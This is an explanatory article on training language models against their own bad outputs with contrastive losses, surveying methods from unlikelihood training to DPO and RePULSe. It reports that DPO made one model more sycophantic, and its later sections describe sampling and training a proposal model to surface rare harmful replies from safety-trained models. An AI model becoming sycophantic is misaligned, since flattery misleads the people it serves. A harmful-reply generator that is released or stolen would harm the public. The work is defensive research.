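# Training language models against their own bad outputs with contrastive losses

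## Why training on good examples leaves bad outputs in place

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and writes by sampling from them. Developers fine-tune a general model for a particular job by training it further on a smaller set of examples of the text they want. The fine-tuned model still produces some text they do not want, such as toxic replies, invented facts or endlessly repeated phrases. Contrastive training on a model's own outputs is a family of methods for reducing such text. Developers sample outputs from the model, label some of them bad, and continue training with a contrastive loss, a training objective that depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of a good output and a bad one.

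The negative is the bad output in such a comparison, and the positive is the acceptable output to the same prompt. A self-generated negative comes from the model being trained or from the checkpoint (a saved copy) where training began. Much of the early evidence dates from 2019 to 2024 and comes from models with about 0.1 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by late-2026 standards.

### The probability of a whole reply

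A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of, say, 50,000 entries. Given the prompt and the text so far, the network computes one number for each vocabulary entry, its logit a. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(token i) = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

These probabilities sum to 1 and form the next-token distribution. To write a reply, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

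The probability of a complete reply y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it. Natural logarithms turn the product into a sum, the sequence log-probability:

log P(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A reply of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of 0.5²⁰, about one in a million, and a log-probability of 20 × ln 0.5, about −13.9. Any particular reply of ordinary length is therefore very improbable, so the useful quantity is the gap between the log-probabilities of two replies. A gap of 2.3 means one reply is about ten times as likely as the other.

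### What counts as a bad output

A label function decides which outputs are bad. It can be a classifier, a rule, a reward model or a person. *CLICK* (Zheng, Ke and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a function c(x, y) that returns 1 for an acceptable reply and 0 for an undesired one. For toxicity, the team used a classifier, a separate, smaller network that they had fine-tuned on conversations with human safety labels. Such a classifier typically computes the probability that a text is toxic, and a cut-off turns that into a yes or no. Zheng and colleagues preferred the binary label because a classifier's exact score may be wrong in ways that training would copy. For repetition, it is enough to use a rule that marks a reply as bad if it keeps repeating the same run of words.

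A reward model gives a single number for a prompt and a reply, with higher meaning better. Developers usually train one on pairs of replies for which people have said which they prefer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the common assumption behind this, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer reply 1 to reply 2 depends only on the difference in reward:

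P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Two replies with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred over the other, while a reply whose reward is 2 higher has about an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to the reward of every reply to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so a reward of 1.5 has no fixed meaning. Reward models are good for ranking replies to one prompt, but to label a reply "bad", a developer must still choose a threshold or compare replies in pairs.

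### What supervised fine-tuning pushes on

Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to train on good examples, minimizes the average of −log P(y | x) over pairs of prompts x and target replies y. This makes the target replies more likely. The loss includes only the targets, so undesired replies can become less likely only because probabilities sum to 1 and any probability the targets gain must come from other text.

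Training on good examples pushes down every token except the correct one in proportion to its current probability, regardless of how bad the token is. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the push on the logits at each position as the target minus the model's current distribution, where the target is a vector with a 1 at the correct token and 0 everywhere else. If the model gives the correct word probability 0.6, a harmless synonym 0.3 and an insult 0.1, the pushes are +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. The synonym gets three times the downward push of the insult only because it was more likely. The push against the insult also shrinks as the insult becomes less likely, so once its probability is down to 0.001, the push is only 0.001 as well.

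So fine-tuning pushes bad tokens down in proportion to their current probability, regardless of how bad they are. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, object that this also suppresses valid alternatives the model would otherwise have kept.

These pushes act on the logits at positions in the training text, but the parameters that produce those logits are used for all text. An update that makes one reply more probable can therefore make similar replies more probable too. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) measured this by fine-tuning the language model OPT-350M on only the preferred replies from a set of human preference pairs. The log-probability of the rejected replies rose along with that of the preferred ones, and sometimes ended up higher. This is probably because both are dialogue replies, and the model mostly learned what such replies look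 like.

### Why the bad outputs survive

The softmax alone ensures that bad outputs keep some probability. An exponential is never zero, so every token has some probability at every step, and so does every string. Decoding rules can exclude the least likely tokens during generation, but they don't change the model, and a bad token that is likely enough can still be chosen.

Likelihood training also discourages the model from removing that remaining probability. The loss on each token in the training text is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) argue in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that models therefore leave a little probability on almost every token. They treat the trained model as a mixture of the true distribution of language and a nearly uniform one, which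 they acknowledge is an idealization.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, leads to errors such as invented facts even when the training text contains no errors. Their proof turns the model into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, minus correction terms that are small in the cases of interest. Where facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, the classifier must do badly. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

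The theorem applies less to toxicity or endless repetition, which are easy to distinguish from good text. It also points to a limit of negative examples. Labelling one wrong birthday as bad leaves 363 other wrong dates, so for facts like these the positive example should be the right date or an admission of not knowing.

How much the remainder matters depends on how often people use the model. Write q for the probability that one sampled reply to a given prompt is bad. It is the sum of P(y | x) over every reply y that the label function rejects, and it can reach a percent or more even when each of those replies is a one-in-a-billion string. The probability of at least one bad reply in n independent samples is

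1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.01 and n = 25, this is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. With a thousand samples it is practically certain.

Zheng and colleagues measured this probability on BlenderBot, a 365-million-parameter dialogue model, using prompts from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. After fine-tuning on only the non-toxic part of the data, the model had a 0.450 probability of giving at least one toxic reply in 25, averaged over prompts. Solving the formula for q gives an average rate of at least 2.4% per reply. This is a minimum because some prompts are much more likely than others to produce toxic replies. With their contrastive method, the probability was 0.084, which corresponds to at least 0.35% per reply.

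The comparison includes no figure for BlenderBot before fine-tuning, so how much the clean data helped is unclear. The classifier that scored the replies was also built on the same labels as the one used in training, although human raters also found the new replies less toxic. Training on bad outputs didn't always help. Unlikelihood training, an earlier method that penalizes them token by token, scored 0.453, no better than clean data alone.

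Models trained only on good examples still repeat themselves and often misrank their own outputs. Welleck and colleagues found that when a likelihood-trained model always chose its most likely next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared the best and worst of several summaries that the summarization model BART had written of the same article, as judged by word overlap with a human summary. BART gave the better one the higher probability in 54.80% of cases, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Likelihood training had given it one reference summary per article and no information about how to rank other summaries. Contrastive training raised its ranking accuracy to 79.63%.

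### Keeping only the best samples

An obvious fix is rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model on its own good outputs. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method as generating several completions per prompt, ranking them with a reward model, and fine-tuning the starting checkpoint on the top ones. Training on the model's own text is an improvement, but the loss is unchanged. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes the method's gradient with a factor of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so wrong answers contribute nothing and the work of finding them is wasted. *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) points out more generally that the standard objective cannot use bad examples, even when a developer has already labelled them.

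The worse replies that fine-tuning discards can be useful for training. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of replies written by weaker models. Fine-tuning on only the better reply of each pair lowered the model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Training on the same pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a contrastive loss that measures log-probabilities relative to a frozen copy of the model, raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5. The gain is small, but both runs used the same better replies, so the difference between them came from adding the worse ones. The negatives came from other models, so the experiment supports contrast in general and not self-generated negatives in particular.

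In a toy experiment from the same paper, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per reply. Fine-tuning it on replies with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, with almost every word a heading, because the contrast pushed the model toward more headings without setting a limit.

### Where the idea came from

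Methods that lower the score of a system's own mistakes predate neural language models, and Welleck and colleagues trace their work back to methods such as the structured perceptron of 2002. Their unlikelihood training of 2019 added a penalty to the usual loss for particular tokens, including ones the model had repeated in its own continuations. In 2022, two methods for summarization and similar tasks, BRIO and SLiC (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*), compared whole sequences instead of tokens. Both sample candidates from a fine-tuned model and train it to give higher probability to those closer to a reference text. Open-ended conversation has no reference text, so in 2023 CLICK used a label function instead. The CLICK paper credits unlikelihood training, BRIO and SLiC as influences. DPO, introduced the same year as a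 simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human preferences, also uses a loss that compares two replies to one prompt.

Contrastive training has since become a standard stage in building language models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on an open model family, describes supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on data that includes samples from the team's own fine-tuned models, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) keeps that order and reports that reinforcement learning gains more after DPO than directly after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also uses negatives. *SRFT* (2025) points out that when correct answers earn a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1, the objective splits into two parts, one that raises the likelihood of the model's correct outputs and one that lowers the likelihood of its incorrect ones.

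Negative examples are widely used, but how they work and what side effects they have remain unsettled. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of the negative part of the loss differs between algorithms, and even between early and late phases of one DPO run. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after its DPO stage as before.

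### The procedure

The methods differ in their losses and in their sources of data, but most follow the same cycle or a part of it:

1. Sample several outputs from the model for each of many prompts.
2. Label every output good or bad with the label function.
3. Pair each negative with a positive to the same prompt.
4. Train the model on the pairs with a contrastive loss, usually with some restraint that holds it near good text or near a frozen copy of itself.
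5. Check on new prompts that bad outputs have become rarer and that the text is still fluent.
6. Repeat with fresh samples from the updated model if too many bad outputs remain.

A model's own bad outputs are the natural negatives because they are the bad strings it actually writes. Lowering the probability of a string the model almost never produces barely reduces q.

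## Sampling varied candidate outputs

Contrastive training can only lower the probability of bad outputs that appear among the candidates. The candidates depend on the decoding method, the procedure that turns a model's next-token distributions into text. A useful pool contains both good and bad outputs for the same prompt, which differ in little besides the fault the developer wants to remove.

### Temperature and nucleus sampling

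Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02 to four possible next tokens, A, B, C and D. Plain sampling draws each token with its assigned probability. Temperature (T) changes these probabilities by dividing every logit by T before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, which makes A more likely, while a temperature of 2 takes their square roots, which makes C and D more likely. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

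Nucleus sampling cuts off the unlikely tokens instead. It sorts the tokens from most to least likely, adds up their probabilities until the total reaches a threshold p, and discards the rest. With p = 0.85, A's probability of 0.60 is too little, but A and B together reach 0.90, so the procedure discards C and D and rescales A and B to 0.67 and 0.33. With p = 0.95 it would keep C as well, and with p = 0.5 it would keep only A.

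| Setting | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (T = 1) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| T = 2 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

Samplers cut off the tail because small risks add up over a long text. If 2% of the probability at every position belongs to tokens that make no sense there, plain sampling picks at least one of them in 64% of 50-token replies (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and the model then has to continue from the mistake.

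### Beam search and diverse beam search

Beam search is deterministic. It looks for the most probable complete texts by keeping a fixed number of partial texts, called beams. At each step it extends every beam with every possible token and keeps the extensions with the highest sequence log-probability. With two beams, the first step in the example keeps A and B. Suppose the best tokens after A have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35, and the best token after B has 0.90. The two-token texts then have probabilities of 0.24 and 0.21 for those starting with A, and 0.27 for the one starting with B. The search keeps the texts with probabilities of 0.27 and 0.24. Greedy decoding would have chosen A at the first step and missed the most probable text.

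The finished beams often differ by only a word or two, because they can all continue the same high-scoring prefix. Diverse beam search divides the beams into groups and penalizes each group for resembling earlier ones. A simple version subtracts a fixed penalty from the log-probability of any token that an earlier group chose at the same position. If the first group picks A and the penalty is 1, A's score for the second group falls from −0.51 to −1.51. This is below B's score of −1.20, so the second group starts with B.

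### What each setting does to the supply of negatives

Low temperatures, small values of p in nucleus sampling, and ordinary beam search all produce near-duplicates, so the candidates for a prompt are often all good or all bad and provide no contrast to train on. These settings also encourage repetition, because a phrase that has occurred once becomes more likely to occur again, and decoding that favors the most likely tokens keeps choosing it. Repetitive candidates are useful for training a model not to repeat itself, but they are the wrong kind of bad output for training it to avoid toxicity.

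Wide decoding produces plenty of bad outputs, but many of them are incoherent. When a toxic reply is also gibberish, the model can lower the loss by making gibberish less likely, and learn little about toxicity. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) compared different negatives, each paired with a correct solution as the positive, on school mathematics problems with the 7-billion-parameter model Mathstral. Unrelated replies were the worst negatives, followed by replies to a related problem, then wrong solutions sampled at a high temperature. Wrong solutions sampled at a moderate temperature gave the strongest final model. In a second experiment, on general chat with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, lowering the temperature helped as long as it stayed above 1. Much lower temperatures made the replies too similar and the results worse.

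Truncation also keeps some bad outputs out of the pool entirely. If an insult starts with a token that nucleus sampling at p = 0.85 excludes, it will never appear, however many candidates the developer draws. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that the support of the sampling distribution, the set of outputs that can appear, helps determine which solutions DPO can reach. The loss has no term for an output outside the support, so that output's probability can change only as a side effect of training on other outputs.

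*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that, even with unlimited data, the model DPO arrives at depends on how often each reply is sampled, unless the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with a single score for each reply. Suppose people prefer reply 1 to reply 2 and reply 2 to reply 3, each by a score difference of 1, but are indifferent between 1 and 3. No set of scores fits all three comparisons. If reply 2 is common in the samples, most informative pairs include it, and the fitted gap between replies 1 and 3 is near 2. If reply 2 is rare, most informative pairs compare 1 and 3 directly, and the gap is near 0. Changing the temperature changes these frequencies, and collecting more data at the same temperature doesn't correct for their effect.

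### Recipes from 2022 and 2023

For toxicity, Zheng and colleagues drew 20 replies per prompt with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9. Their base model, BlenderBot, produced about 5 toxic replies in 20 on the deliberately provocative training prompts. At that 25% rate, a set of 20 is almost certain to include a toxic reply. At 1%, only 18% of prompts would yield one, and at 0.1%, only 2% would. Finding rarer faults by drawing more candidates soon takes a lot of compute, so some developers train a separate sampler to find such outputs.

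For repetition, the same team prompted the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with the first 32 tokens of Wikipedia passages and sampled 12 continuations of each: 3 at p = 0.5, 4 at p = 0.7 and 5 at p = 0.9. Lower values of p usually lead to more repetition, so the low-p samples probably supplied most of the negatives and the high-p samples most of the positives. Using several values meant that no single setting had to produce both.

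The BRIO method for summarization uses diverse beam search. Liu and colleagues generated 16 candidates per article with either BART (about 400 million parameters) or PEGASUS (568 million). Some news summaries in the data contain the phrase "click here", left over from web links, and BART learned to reproduce it, doing so in 96 of its 11,490 test summaries. After contrastive training, the model never produced the phrase, probably because candidates containing it rarely scored well against the reference summaries, according to the team. If every candidate for an article had contained the phrase, ranking them would have given the model no signal against it. Liu and colleagues tried no other way of generating candidates but suggested that others might work better.

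Zhao and colleagues made that comparison for their method, SLiC, with a 500-million-parameter PEGASUS model and 15 candidates per input. Averaged over four summarization datasets, word overlap with the reference summaries improved on the fine-tuned model's by 3.70% with candidates from beam search, 3.51% with nucleus sampling and 3.26% with diverse beam search. The best method varied between datasets. Diversity seems to have mattered little here, but SLiC only needs candidates to be ranked, which is possible even when they are similar. Training against a rare fault is harder, because most pools of similar candidates would not contain it.

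Some methods take their negatives from elsewhere in the training batch, the group of examples the model processes together. In machine translation, this means treating the correct translations of other sentences as wrong answers for the current one. *CoNT* (An, Feng and colleagues, 2022) adds the model's own outputs from diverse beam search to these batch negatives. For a German sentence meaning "leave that up to us", the batch negatives included "this is frightening" and "they sell certificates", which any working translation model can already reject. The model's own outputs included mistakes it really makes, such as "leave that quiet to us" and "let's take that quietly". *CoNT* recommends ordinary likelihood training first, so that the model's outputs are good enough to be worth comparing.

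When CoNT used a loss that ranks candidates by quality, adding the model's own outputs raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 29.86 to 30.91 for Romanian to English and from 34.47 to 35.55 for German to English. Likelihood training alone gave 28.21 and 34.18. With a loss that treats every negative as equally wrong, the model's own outputs still helped on Romanian but made no difference on German (34.45 and 34.46), perhaps because some of them were nearly correct. These results may not fully carry over to larger models or to losses that compare log-probabilities, because the models had about 60 million parameters and CoNT compares internal representations of the texts. CoNT also takes two to four times as long to train as the likelihood baseline.

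### How many candidates, and at what temperature

More recent experiments vary these settings for DPO on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most report results on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which a GPT-4 model judges whether the trained model's answer is better than a fixed baseline model's. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. This win rate measures general helpfulness, so it is only indirect evidence of whether training removes a particular fault.

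In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the sampling temperature for Gemma-2-9B-it. They sampled five replies per prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and worst as the training pair. Their consistency score compares the probability the model gives each token in a reply with the probability it typically gives tokens it samples itself. A score near 1 means the reply is typical of the model.

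| Temperature | Consistency | Reward gap between best and worst | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.0148 | 70.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.0153 | 71.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.0157 | 72.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.0162 | 70.6 |

Higher temperatures made the replies more varied and widened the gap between the best and worst, but also made the replies less typical of the model. The average reward hardly changed. The win rate was highest at a temperature of 0.7, but it varied by less than two points across the temperatures tested, and chance alone could move a win rate near 70% by about 1.6 points on 805 questions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote the first four tokens of every reply to raise the quality. The best temperature could be different for entirely self-generated replies, and the team used 0.8 for those.

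The number of candidates has a larger effect. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the best and worst of n replies sampled at temperature 0.8. Before this training, the model had a win rate of 23.75%. Training raised it to 31.86% with two replies per prompt and 45.23% with five. Sampling more than five replies helped little or not at all, with win rates of 46.88% for 20 replies, 42.98% for 60 and 42.01% for 400.

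The drop comes from always using the worst reply as the negative. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the worst of 5 replies lies on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 400 about 3. Such an extreme reply is probably bad in an unusual way, and the model seems to learn to recognize outliers. Its training loss was lowest on these pairs, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as overfitting. When they drew 400 replies but used a less extreme one as the negative, the win rate rose to 49.09%. So a larger pool helps, provided the developer doesn't simply pair the best reply with the worst.

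Other results fit this reading. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* reports steady but diminishing gains from longer candidate lists, using a loss that compares the best reply with all the others, not just the worst. Wang and colleagues used only the best and worst replies in their InCo-DPO experiments. They found that performance levelled off as they sampled more candidates, and that five gave the best balance of compute and quality. For faults that occur in a good share of replies, 5 to 20 candidates per prompt therefore looks like a sensible starting point.

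### When the deployed model decodes differently

The quantity that matters is q, the probability of a bad reply, under the settings people actually use. If a developer samples candidates at p = 0.85 but deploys the model with plain sampling, none of the training replies will contain C at that point, yet users will see it there 8% of the time. The opposite mismatch wastes effort on negatives that the deployed decoder would exclude anyway.

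SLiC offers the most direct test of how much this matters. Zhao and colleagues trained models on candidates from either beam search or nucleus sampling, then evaluated each model with both methods. The scores below measure word overlap with the reference summaries (ROUGE-1, out of 100) for news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, when the model generates five summaries and keeps the most probable one.

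| Training candidates | Tested with beam search | Tested with nucleus sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 44.78 | 44.43 |
| From beam search | 46.72 | 45.35 |
| From nucleus sampling | 46.47 | 45.58 |

Matching the two methods added about a quarter of a point, while contrastive training added one to two points. On a dataset of Reddit stories, candidates from nucleus sampling scored higher even when the test used beam search (31.10 against 30.25). BRIO's improvement also held for much wider beam searches than the one that produced its candidates. Widening the beam from 4 to 100 lowered BART's score from 44.29 to 42.79, because the search found summaries that were more probable but worse. After contrastive training, the same change raised the score from 47.78 to 48.23.

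The repetition experiment by Zheng and colleagues had a larger mismatch between training and testing. They trained on nucleus samples but tested with greedy decoding, where repetition is most frequent. The share of repeated two-token sequences still fell from 69% to 20%. Including candidates sampled at p = 0.5 probably helped, since they are closest to greedy output, but the team did not test the mixture against a single value of p.

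Outside summarization and repetition, the evidence is thinner. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a DPO-trained model improved as the test temperature fell, while a model trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method) got worse. The paper suggests this happened because PPO had trained on samples at temperature 1.0. This is plausible, but the two methods differ in many other ways.

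Even with identical sampling settings, the original candidates can stop matching the model's outputs once training begins, because training changes the probabilities that determine the nucleus. Suppose token B starts a toxic phrase and training lowers its probability from 0.30 to 0.05, with the other three tokens sharing the difference in proportion to their existing probabilities. A rises to 0.81 and C to 0.11. At p = 0.85, the nucleus now consists of A and C, and the model picks C 12% of the time. If C starts an insult, the trained model will produce a fault missing from the original pool, and only fresh samples from the updated model would reveal it.

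## Finding bad outputs that are too rare to sample

When one reply in 1,000 is bad, 20 samples contain a bad one only about 2% of the time, and a developer would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of finding one. Successful training makes bad replies rarer and so harder to find. Once the rate has fallen to one in 10,000, drawing 20 samples per prompt produces a bad reply for only about one prompt in 500, leaving the other 499 with no negative example to train on.

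Such low rates are common in safety-trained models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five such models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests with greedy decoding, but gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% when sampled 10,000 times per request. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The classifier that judged the replies may have wrongly flagged some of them as harmful. Over 10,000 samples, even a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would flag at least one harmless reply for 63% of requests.

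### A second model that searches for bad replies

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called RePULSe. It trains a second language model, the proposal, to write the bad replies that the main model rarely writes. The main model trains at the same time, learning to make those replies less likely.

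The method starts from a target distribution, which specifies how often each reply should turn up in the search:

σ(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · exp(−β r(x, y))

This takes the main model's probability for each reply, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially as the reward r falls, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A larger β puts more emphasis on low rewards. Because p(y | x) is part of the formula, the target favors bad replies that the model is relatively likely to write. Here is an invented example with β = 2:

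| Reply | Model's probability | Reward | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answer | 98.9% | 2 | 4.2% |
| Dull answer | 1% | 0 | 2.3% |
| Insult | 0.09% | −3 | 84.1% |
| Threat | 0.01% | −3 | 9.3% |

Insults and threats together make up one in 1,000 of the model's replies but 93% of the target, where insults are still nine times as common as threats.

Sampling from the target exactly is impractical, because it would mean scoring every possible reply. The proposal only approximates it, and importance weighting corrects for the difference. Each reply that the proposal writes gets the weight

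w = p(y | x) · exp(−β r(x, y)) / g(y | x)

where g(y | x) is the proposal's probability of writing it. The weights for each prompt are then rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the proposal writes helpful answers 30% of the time, dull ones 19%, insults 50% and threats 1%. A helpful answer then has a weight of 0.06, a dull one 0.05, an insult 0.73 and a threat 4.03. In a batch of two insults and one helpful answer, each insult counts for 48% and the helpful answer for 4%, so the main model is barely pushed away from the helpful answer.

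### Why the proposal should cover many kinds of fault

The large weight on threats is a sign that the proposal produces too few of them. Zhao and colleagues drew four or five replies per prompt in their main experiments. With five, a threat would appear in only 5% of batches. The large weight makes up for this on average, but most batches would contain no threats to train against. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this under-coverage. They point out that it is hard to detect from the proposal's own samples, because the neglected outputs rarely appear there.

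To encourage coverage, Zhao and colleagues trained the proposal to minimize a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

D(σ ‖ g) = Σ σ(y | x) log(σ(y | x) / g(y | x))

If the target is half insults and half threats and the proposal produces only insults, this divergence, D(σ ‖ g), is infinite. The reverse divergence, D(g ‖ σ), averages over the proposal's own outputs and is ln 2, or about 0.69, so minimizing it would penalize the proposal only mildly for never producing threats.

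*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao et al.) used a contrastive method to sample undesirable outputs from a pretrained model, and the training loss for the proposal adapts that method. A simpler loss with the same aim worked less well in the larger RePULSe experiments. When every sample for a prompt was identical, the simpler loss made that reply still more likely, and the proposal could collapse onto it.

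### The combined gradient

The main model's parameters move against this gradient:

−E₍y∼p₎[(r(x, y) − b) ∇log p(y | x)] + α E₍y∼σ₎[∇log p(y | x)]

The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning on the model's own samples. The baseline b is the average reward of the other samples for the prompt, so replies that score above it become more likely and the rest less likely. The second term lowers the log-probability of the replies found by the search. Setting α = 0 leaves only ordinary reinforcement learning. Values of α between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best. Higher values reduced average performance too much, and lower ones did little to reduce bad outputs.

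RePULSe is similar to contrastive training, but it doesn't pair each negative with a positive. Zhao and colleagues tried comparing the low-reward samples with one another and raising the probability of those that scored above the group's average. Since nearly all of the samples were bad, the main model soon learned to write the less bad ones. A developer who uses a targeted search to build training pairs should therefore take the positives from somewhere else.

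A short calculation shows where the benefit of the second model comes from. The target equals p(y | x) · exp(−β r) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes it sum to 1. Substituting this into the second term turns the average over σ into an average over p, and the whole gradient becomes that of ordinary reinforcement learning with a modified reward:

r(x, y) − (α / Z) · exp(−β r(x, y))

With unlimited samples, a developer could therefore apply this harsher penalty directly, without the proposal. But bad replies rarely appear in just a few samples per prompt, so the penalty would hardly ever apply without the proposal to produce them.

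### What the experiments found

The first experiment by Zhao and colleagues was small enough to compute the probability of a bad output exactly. They trained DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2, to continue the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. The reward came from a toxicity classifier, and an output counted as bad if it contained any token from a short list, mostly swear words. The probability of a bad output is the probability that the first token is on the list, plus the probability that only the second is. Computing this takes about 50,000 evaluations of the model, one for each possible first token.

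Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe eventually reduced it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward. But the reward did not measure fluency, and by the end the trained model was writing phrases such as "member member". The result supports the argument about rare samples, but it does not show that bad outputs can be removed without making the model less fluent.

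The larger experiments used two chat models and 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. Training also used KL divergence to penalize moving away from the starting model, which helped preserve fluency.

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Maximum output | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
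| Bad output | Reward below −5 | Reward below −7 |
| Test samples per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs per method | 10 | 5 |

The team set the thresholds low after reading samples, so that most outputs below them were plainly unacceptable. This misses milder faults but avoids counting merely irrelevant text as bad. The team used the same reward model for training and evaluation, so the evaluation could not detect harmful replies that it scores too highly.

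RePULSe needs two sets of samples at each step, one from each model. To keep the comparison fair, every method got the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made only half as many updates to the main model. The experiments measured the share of bad outputs and the average return, which is the reward minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the second setting, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between the two than standard reinforcement learning, the modified reward, or a version that used the main model as its own proposal. In the first setting, it was better only where the share of bad outputs was already low. With equal numbers of updates, its advantage was larger in both settings. In a test on ten prompts, models trained with RePULSe also appeared more resistant to an automated adversarial attack.

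Near the end of training, reducing bad outputs further means giving up some average return. Even the model with the highest possible return produces some bad outputs, because the penalty keeps it close to a starting model that produces them. RePULSe can reduce the loss of return but can't eliminate it.

The advantage also depended on the models being nearly fully trained. With weaker penalties, where the main model still had much to learn, RePULSe trained for two passes through the prompts could beat the other methods trained for two passes, but it was far behind those methods trained for four. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to overtake them with enough training, but did not have the computing power to check.

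It is also unclear whether the method would work on much larger models and longer outputs. The proposal can start as a copy of the main model, and if that model almost never misbehaves, the proposal has few bad examples to learn from. The exponential target helps because it gives more weight to worse replies even when all are acceptable. A simpler target that accepted only replies below a reward threshold did worse in limited tests, perhaps because it gives no signal when no sample falls below the threshold. On ordinary prompts, the trained proposals also tended to write nonsense, which is a poor negative example.

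### The risk of training a harmful model

The proposal learns to write the replies a developer least wants. Zhao and colleagues consider this harmless at the size of their models, but warn that a capable proposal could do serious damage if someone released, stole or misused it. They add that their method creates no fundamentally new danger, because ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward reversed would produce something similar. That is true for anyone who already has a capable model and can train it, but it is less reassuring for a company whose models are secret, because a thief who took the finished proposal would not need to train anything. The company would have to protect the proposal at least as carefully as the main model, or delete it after training.

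### Cheaper ways to find negatives

Drawing more samples needs no second model, but finding rare faults this way takes a lot of compute, and most of the extra samples are repetitive. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) reduces the repetition by generating only the beginnings of many replies, then completing a varied subset of them. This took 8% to 29% of the time needed to complete every reply.

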